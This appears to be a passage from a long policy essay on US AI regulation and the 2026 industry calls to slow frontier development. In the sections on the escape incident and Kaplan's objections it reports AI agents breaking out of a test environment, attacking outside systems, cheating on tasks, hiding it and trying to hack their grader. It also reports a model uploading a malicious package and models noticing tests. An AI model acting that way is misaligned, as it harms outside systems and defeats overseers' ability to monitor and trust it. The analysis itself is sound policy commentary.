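
### The repeal of Biden's order and the DeepSeek argument

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model nearly as good as OpenAI's o1, on the same day. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, responded in a post that Abiri quotes. He wrote that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not.

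R1 can't have caused the repeal, because Republicans had already promised it in their July 2024 platform. They complained there that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and the passage did not mention China. Sacks also misjudged both countries. Biden's order had set no safety standard, so it is unlikely to have held American companies back much, and China already required public chatbots to pass a security assessment. If anything, R1 showed that a company could nearly catch up despite facing stricter rules on release than any American competitor.

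On 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told the international AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". His better argument was that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company.

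The companies adopted the same language when the White House asked for advice on an AI plan in March. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wrote of strengthening American dominance too, but wanted the government to be able to test powerful models quickly. In May Sam Altman, who had proposed licensing to the Senate two years earlier, told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had more competitors by then. It also had less reason to offer such a rule, because the government was no longer likely to impose one.

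The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan recommended removing rules that slow AI, building data centres faster, and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It also called for government tests of frontier models for national security risks, research into how models work, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA.

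### The attempts to stop state laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that without this ban the United States would lose to China. But Congress had passed no federal law to replace the state ones, so the ban would have left AI governed mostly by the companies themselves and by general laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination.

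Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to broadband funding and then by cutting it to five years. On 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Attorneys general from both parties and many Republican governors had objected, and several senators wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or on copying musicians' voices. Senators were unwilling to give up laws that their own voters liked for the sake of the race with China.

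Supporters of preemption, which means overriding state laws with a national one, failed again when they tried to add it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. It also directed his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws. State child safety laws were exempt only from this proposed law, not from the rest of the order. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so they remained in force until a court or Congress acted, but the order made passing them riskier.

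### The laws that California and New York passed

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to work out a better approach. They recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and describe their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI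 asked Newsom to treat companies that already followed federal or European rules as complying with California's.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, shortly after Trump's order, but only once legislators had agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. Under the final version, a new state office will oversee developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours, and the highest fine is $3 million. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

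Both states therefore kept the duty to disclose but gave up the power to stop a release. This may have been a sensible compromise, since disclosure places little burden on companies and gives later legislators evidence. But a company could still release a model with alarming risks after disclosing them honestly.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI increased its spending on federal lobbying from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, when Meta spent roughly $24 million. The larger sums went into elections. The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife. It wanted light national rules in place of state ones. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.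 Meta set up its own groups and planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Leading the Future had raised about six times as much by then. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would protect it from competition. SB 53 doesn't fit that accusation well, because its main duties apply to Anthropic itself but not to small companies.

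It is hard to know what the money achieved. New York weakened its law after heavy lobbying, but the Senate voted against the ban that the industry wanted. The spending is clearer evidence of motive, since people who only wanted the same rules for their competitors would have had little reason to spend so much opposing laws that applied to every large developer.

### Congress in 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws on frontier AI for three years, and that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers. Illinois had just passed its own frontier AI safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

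The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models and narrowing the preemption. According to Capitol Releases, the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft in June but endorsed the new version. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the revised bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it before release and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those that have spent $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion must also hire a licensed outside body that can examine their records at any time.

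If this body finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. At a hearing, the government has to justify the order.

| | Models covered | Power to stop a release | Highest fine | Outcome |
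|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Yes, for an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 30% of the cost of the computing power used in training | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | No | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to SB 53 | No | $3 million | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
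| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | $10 million per violation per day | Introduced in July 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act's standard for the outside bodies is weaker than the rest of the bill. These bodies must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster is an expected loss of only $10 million, and almost any popular model would bring larger benefits. Unless regulators define the test more strictly, a very useful model could pass despite a risk that few people would accept.

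The sponsors also cite competition. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Republican Erin Houchin argues that innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". She notes that an advanced American AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes an attempt in August to add rules on containing models after this incident, which involved OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

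By September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. California had given up the duty of care and the power to block models to get SB 53 passed. In the House, however, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committees over the summer had reached a vote of the full chamber by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

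In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and was paying for a campaign in favour of safety rules, but it still preferred a bill that would restrict it less.

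Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest in the other direction. In September they introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that current systems already have the listed traits. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Other Democrats preferred lawsuits or a separate framework for catastrophic risks, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

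### The administration's position

Trump's view had changed little. On 13 September 2026, a day after the head of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, he blamed such warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation might be needed but gave no details, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails", provided the United States kept its lead. Garekar concluded in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

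On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. In Paris the administration had mocked "hand-wringing", so these steps marked some change, but they returned US policy roughly to where it had been in July 2023, when Biden collected his own voluntary commitments.

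The government still tests models through a centre in the Commerce Department. The centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Testers who answer to officials intent on winning the AI race may find it harder to report problems with an American model.

### Whether a lead lasts

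Abiri calls the reasoning behind these policies the "Regulation Sacrifice", a bet that a country can win the AI race first and fix the problems later. This reasoning holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow progress enough to matter, and moving faster makes the country safer.

Abiri has good evidence that individual advantages disappear quickly. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Part of this narrowing is an illusion, because the best models were close to full marks on MMLU and had little room to improve. But the gap also shrank because companies learn from one another's published work, hire one another's researchers, and can do the same work ever more cheaply. The price of GPT-3.5-level answers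 fell about 280-fold in under two years.

Recent estimates suggest that the gap has not closed, though. In June 2026 Sacks, who had left the White House by then, put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek's founder had privately estimated 12 to 18 months. Abiri is right that no single breakthrough stays exclusive for long, but this doesn't prove that the overall lead is worthless. A country can stay several months ahead for years if it keeps making new advances, even if its rivals copy each one. A lead of a few months would matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly.

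### How much rules slow progress

Abiri uses examples from other industries to show that regulation can help innovation. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut their approval time by 40%, but that is compared with the regulator's ordinary procedure, not with having no procedure. The American drug regulator reduced its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave it deadlines and more money, but 9.9 months is still longer than the lead Sacks claims for the United States. His worry would be reasonable if every AI model needed a review like that.

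None of the main American laws or bills requires a delay, and the effect of one would depend on whether it held up releases or research. If a developer had to test each model for a month before release, every model would come out a month late, but the company could build the next one in the meantime, so the delays wouldn't add up. If a rule instead slowed research by 10%, a rival that kept its old speed would gain about 1.2 months a year and close a six-month lead in five years. Rules like those in SB 53 mostly require paperwork about tests that the leading companies already run, so they probably slow companies much less than either example would.

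There is little sign so far that disclosure rules have slowed AI companies. Private investment in American AI more than doubled in 2025, even as states passed 150 AI laws. This is weak evidence, because investment might have been higher without those laws, and SB 53 took effect only in 2026. A suspension under the FRONTIER Act would slow a company far more, especially if it stopped the company from using its own model for research, but it would apply only when a catastrophe seemed imminent. The premise that rules slow AI companies is therefore false for disclosure rules, but it could be true for a licensing system with slow reviews.

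### Whether speed makes a country safer

Trump said in September that winning the AI race would itself help address AI's risks. The strongest argument for this idea is that a country with the most capable model can use it to find weaknesses in its own banks, hospitals and power grids, and repair them before an enemy has a similar tool. A strong military lead may also deter attacks.

But these benefits depend on keeping the model away from enemies in the meantime. If spies steal its weights in the first week, the six-month lead is gone. Most of the companies that Wang and colleagues scored had shown no public evidence of protecting their weights. Laws requiring companies to guard their weights and report thefts would therefore help preserve a lead.

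Abiri argues that fast, unregulated development makes a country less safe at every stage, because it spreads tools for cyberattacks and disinformation now, could later help small groups make biological weapons, and might eventually produce systems that nobody controls. The July 2026 incident, in which an American system escaped its tests, fits this concern but doesn't settle the matter, since the harm from one escape may be small compared with the harm of losing a war. The premise that faster development makes a country safer is most plausible for military uses against a hostile state and least plausible for accidents, which a faster developer is more likely to have first.

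Abiri considers all three premises false, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. But his point that the argument needs all three is important. If each premise independently had a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about one in five.

### The case for light rules without a race

Some good arguments for light regulation do not depend on competition with China. A start-up that sells hiring or medical software across the country may face different definitions, paperwork and deadlines in each state. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI, then postponed it because legislators could not agree on how to make it workable. A company of ten people can't afford the lawyers that a large company can hire to keep up with these differences and changes. California's laws also affect products for people in other states, who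 have no vote there.

This is a good argument for a single national law, though not for banning state laws while passing nothing in their place. The argument is weakest for the frontier laws, which cover only a few very rich companies and already resemble one another. The FRONTIER Act would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. It would therefore replace the state laws that are most alike and leave most of the differences that trouble small companies.

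Delays also harm people, even if nobody can identify them. Suppose a new medical model would save 10,000 lives a year. A three-month delay would result in 2,500 more deaths. It would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an accident that kills a million people by more than 0.25 percentage points. Whether three months of tests would achieve that depends on the model, and nobody can measure such small probabilities well. A rule that delays every model equally will almost certainly be too strict for most and may be too lax for a few. This supports rules that target the most capable models, which is roughly what SB 1047 tried to do.

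A government that has the power to block AI models can abuse it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. An official who can suspend models could threaten a company in the same way over a political quarrel. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates, hearings and appeals would limit this danger, and Anthropic's requirement that the government go to court first would limit it more. But a court that needs several weeks to decide may be too slow to stop a model that is already causing harm.

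## The 2026 calls to slow down by the companies in the race

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI said that AI was advancing too fast and that the industry should slow down. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training if it could not make its models safe enough. Dropping the promise was consistent with the later calls to slow down, because both came from the belief that one company achieves little by slowing down alone.

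### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 frontier safety policy required it to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced this requirement with a published list of safety goals and regular reports on risk. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that no one would benefit if Anthropic stopped while its competitors carried on.

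Anthropic gave other reasons too. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model was dangerous, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and American politics had turned against regulation. It had also come to think that no company acting alone could meet some of the policy's requirements for future models, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states. The last reason is awkward because it means Anthropic gave up the promise just as it was becoming more likely to have to keep it.

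The argument about competitors has some force, since careless companies set the pace if the careful ones stop. But Anthropic already knew this in 2023, when it hoped other companies would make similar promises and governments would turn them into law. By 2026 this had only partly happened.

### The employees' statement

As late as June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for audits rather than a slowdown. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his essay on the gap between the speed of AI and that of politics, and Anthropic's call at the time for binding audits of frontier models.

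In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on recursive self-improvement. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, in case the world needed them.

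Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Google's vice-president for AI safety. These people were in charge of the race, whereas the 2023 pause letter came mostly from people outside it. But the employees' request was much more modest than the pause letter's. They wanted the option of slowing down, and no company had to change anything in the meantime. Some were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave unilaterally, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

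### An escape and a resignation

The same month, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated and published a report in August. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says the agents organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

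The incident mattered because it documented a danger that had been hypothetical. Anthropic had such problems too. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, notes that the company's Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even if the report is right, this alone doesn't show that they did so for fear of a rival.

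In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then gave a personal estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%, and said he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Martin overstates this in writing that Hubinger echoed Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken".

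AP-NORC reported in October that most American adults already thought AI was developing too fast. As in 2023, though, agreeing with this in a survey is much easier than voting on it.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

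He called his remedy pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
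3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its competitors did. Banks already work under a similar arrangement, in which government supervisors sometimes have desks alongside the staff.

Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because companies would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks. Using them to study such dangers, he wrote, would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in these ways, so researchers can find out why and test remedies. He believed that spending an extra year or two on this work would greatly reduce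 the risk.

This is a good argument about technical research, and it matches Anthropic's older view that safety work needs frontier models. It is a weaker reply to the pause letter, whose signers wanted to spend the six months agreeing on safety rules and a system of outside audits. People can negotiate those without a dangerous model to study. Three years later, Amodei signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down deliberately. Some of those tools might exist now if governments and companies had started on them in 2023.

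### What the rivals agreed to

Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours, according to Martin, even though their companies had been competing for customers and researchers for years, and OpenAI and xAI had also been fighting in court. But they gave up nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down. Martin thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage.

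The stock market made restraint harder. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. Martin also cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5% of American output in 2027, so a real slowdown would affect much more than the companies. Altman said OpenAI would put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A private company faces less pressure from quarterly results, but OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

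OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document called for outside evaluators and that President Trump described it as "morally binding". The accord adopted part of Amodei's first step but left out the slowdown. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. OpenAI launched a series of new products the same day, including a more independent personal assistant.

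The companies then had to decide what to limit. In October Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to slow AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn. It also invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself. The finding supports the first of Amodei's two reasons, and outsiders could not have reached it without this kind of access.

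Anthropic sold its shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most of any company in history. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced steps the company was taking on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical employees moved from building more capable models to work such as alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research.

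The 14-day wait is aimed directly at recursive self-improvement, but its effect depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a new model makes Anthropic's researchers 20% faster than the old one did, they lose 20% of two weeks' progress by waiting two weeks to use it, or a little under three days. If it made them three times as fast, they would lose four weeks' progress at the old speed. The rule therefore has little effect in ordinary times but much more if AI research starts to accelerate sharply, which is when Anthropic would most want it.

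Amodei called a six-week training delay a substantial sacrifice, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave a median forecast that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day of delay.

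The two figures measure different things. Anthropic may lose several weeks in its competition with OpenAI, but its smaller experiments continue during the delay, so it will start the January training run with better methods than it would have had in November. Its competitors also keep working. The forecast leaves out the main purpose of the delay, which is to make Anthropic's weights harder to steal. If Anthropic achieves that in those six weeks, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

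Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic lets them publish what they see.

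Investors seem not to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though the rise may have had other causes, and some of it may have come before anyone read the essay. Still, Anthropic had said in February that it could gain nothing by stopping alone, and it had now delayed a model alone with no obvious penalty in its first two weeks on the stock market. By then it was widely seen as the leader, and caution is less risky for a leader than for a company trying to catch up.

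### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's main contribution was a way to measure what companies would be limiting. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had signed the July statement, proposed perplexity as the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by giving every possible token a probability. To measure perplexity, researchers run the model on text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-perplexity. Suppose the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and their average is 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the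 power of this average, or about 2.15. The model's average uncertainty was therefore equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, whichever methods a company uses to improve it. OpenAI tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unnamed internal model, on code it had kept out of their training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the results as evidence that pretraining is still producing gains. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know what they would be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this is a perplexity of about 2. He also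 expected models to recognise more often that they were being tested, which would make the tests less informative.

Pachocki therefore wanted developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they could monitor AI much better. One possible milestone was a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors see where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

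On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because a limit that can rise restrains a company only if somebody else decides when it rises. But Altman and Brockman also said that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. Few heads of AI companies had given a reason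 like this to limit capability itself, whether or not alignment succeeds.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on a common measure. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that a company could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, usually after pretraining. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more effort into this later stage.

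That could make models more dangerous as well as more capable. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its score, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the program grading them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that later training alone might produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That AI could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

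Larsen and colleagues illustrate the problem of manipulation with a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite if the test contained a Z, because it assigns that letter zero probability. Auditors would notice such a crude trick but might miss subtler ones.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 980 for each. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their log-perplexities are 0.98 and 0.70, and the second is already in the range that worries Pachocki. A simple per-token limit would therefore stop Anthropic well before OpenAI, so Anthropic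 has a commercial reason to object as well as technical ones. A fairly easy solution is to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens and have a third party run the test.

A limit on finished models may also create risks later. Companies would go on discovering better training methods that they were not allowed to use at full scale. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. If somebody stole the unused methods, a less careful developer would benefit. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would prefer to limit the discovery of new methods too. They still support Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because time gained now is valuable and companies could improve a flawed standard later.

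Kaplan's post also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use that number as a threshold for which models they cover, so his report weakens the case for the main alternative, regulating models by the computing power used to train them. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but better methods have made it a poor guide to what a single model can do. Measuring a model's abilities directly, as Pachocki wants to, is harder than counting operations but may be the only approach that keeps working as methods improve.

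### Critics of the slowdown

Many critics thought the companies should not be setting the terms of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. A general slowdown would favour whichever company was ahead when it began. On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

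Amodei replied to this kind of criticism in his November essay. He tells recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more of this influence but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic has this influence but considers its standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so getting other companies to meet it does not justify speeding up the field. Yoshua Bengio had gone further in October, urging safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies.

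Like the 2023 testimony, a call for rules that bind rivals doesn't show a company's motive. Anthropic's actions in November count somewhat in its favour, because they put it at a disadvantage if competitors ignore them. Its lobbying counts against it, because only weeks earlier it had been circulating its own weaker bill in Congress. In the November essay, Amodei instead wanted testing by agencies or by organisations they license, and said a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed. This was a large change in a short time, and it came after critics had seen the bill.

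Other critics fear that only one side will slow down. Journalists, courts and whistleblowers would probably expose an American company that broke an agreement, but a Chinese laboratory could break it unseen. Amodei shares this concern, which is one reason he rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks could in principle use up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead. But Chinese companies would gain that much only if American progress stopped completely, and the forecast of two to three days suggests that it barely slowed. A delay of a year or two, which Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk, would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or chip controls held it back.

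Other researchers doubt that AI is about to escape its developers' control. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Evidently AI can speed up well-defined research, as METR found at Anthropic, without yet producing many good ideas of its own. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast AI's effects are felt. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right, governments would do better to repair vulnerable software and prepare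 institutions than to negotiate over training runs. These measures would also help if Amodei is right, so the two sides disagree more about whether the measures will be enough than about whether to start with them.

### Competition law and verification

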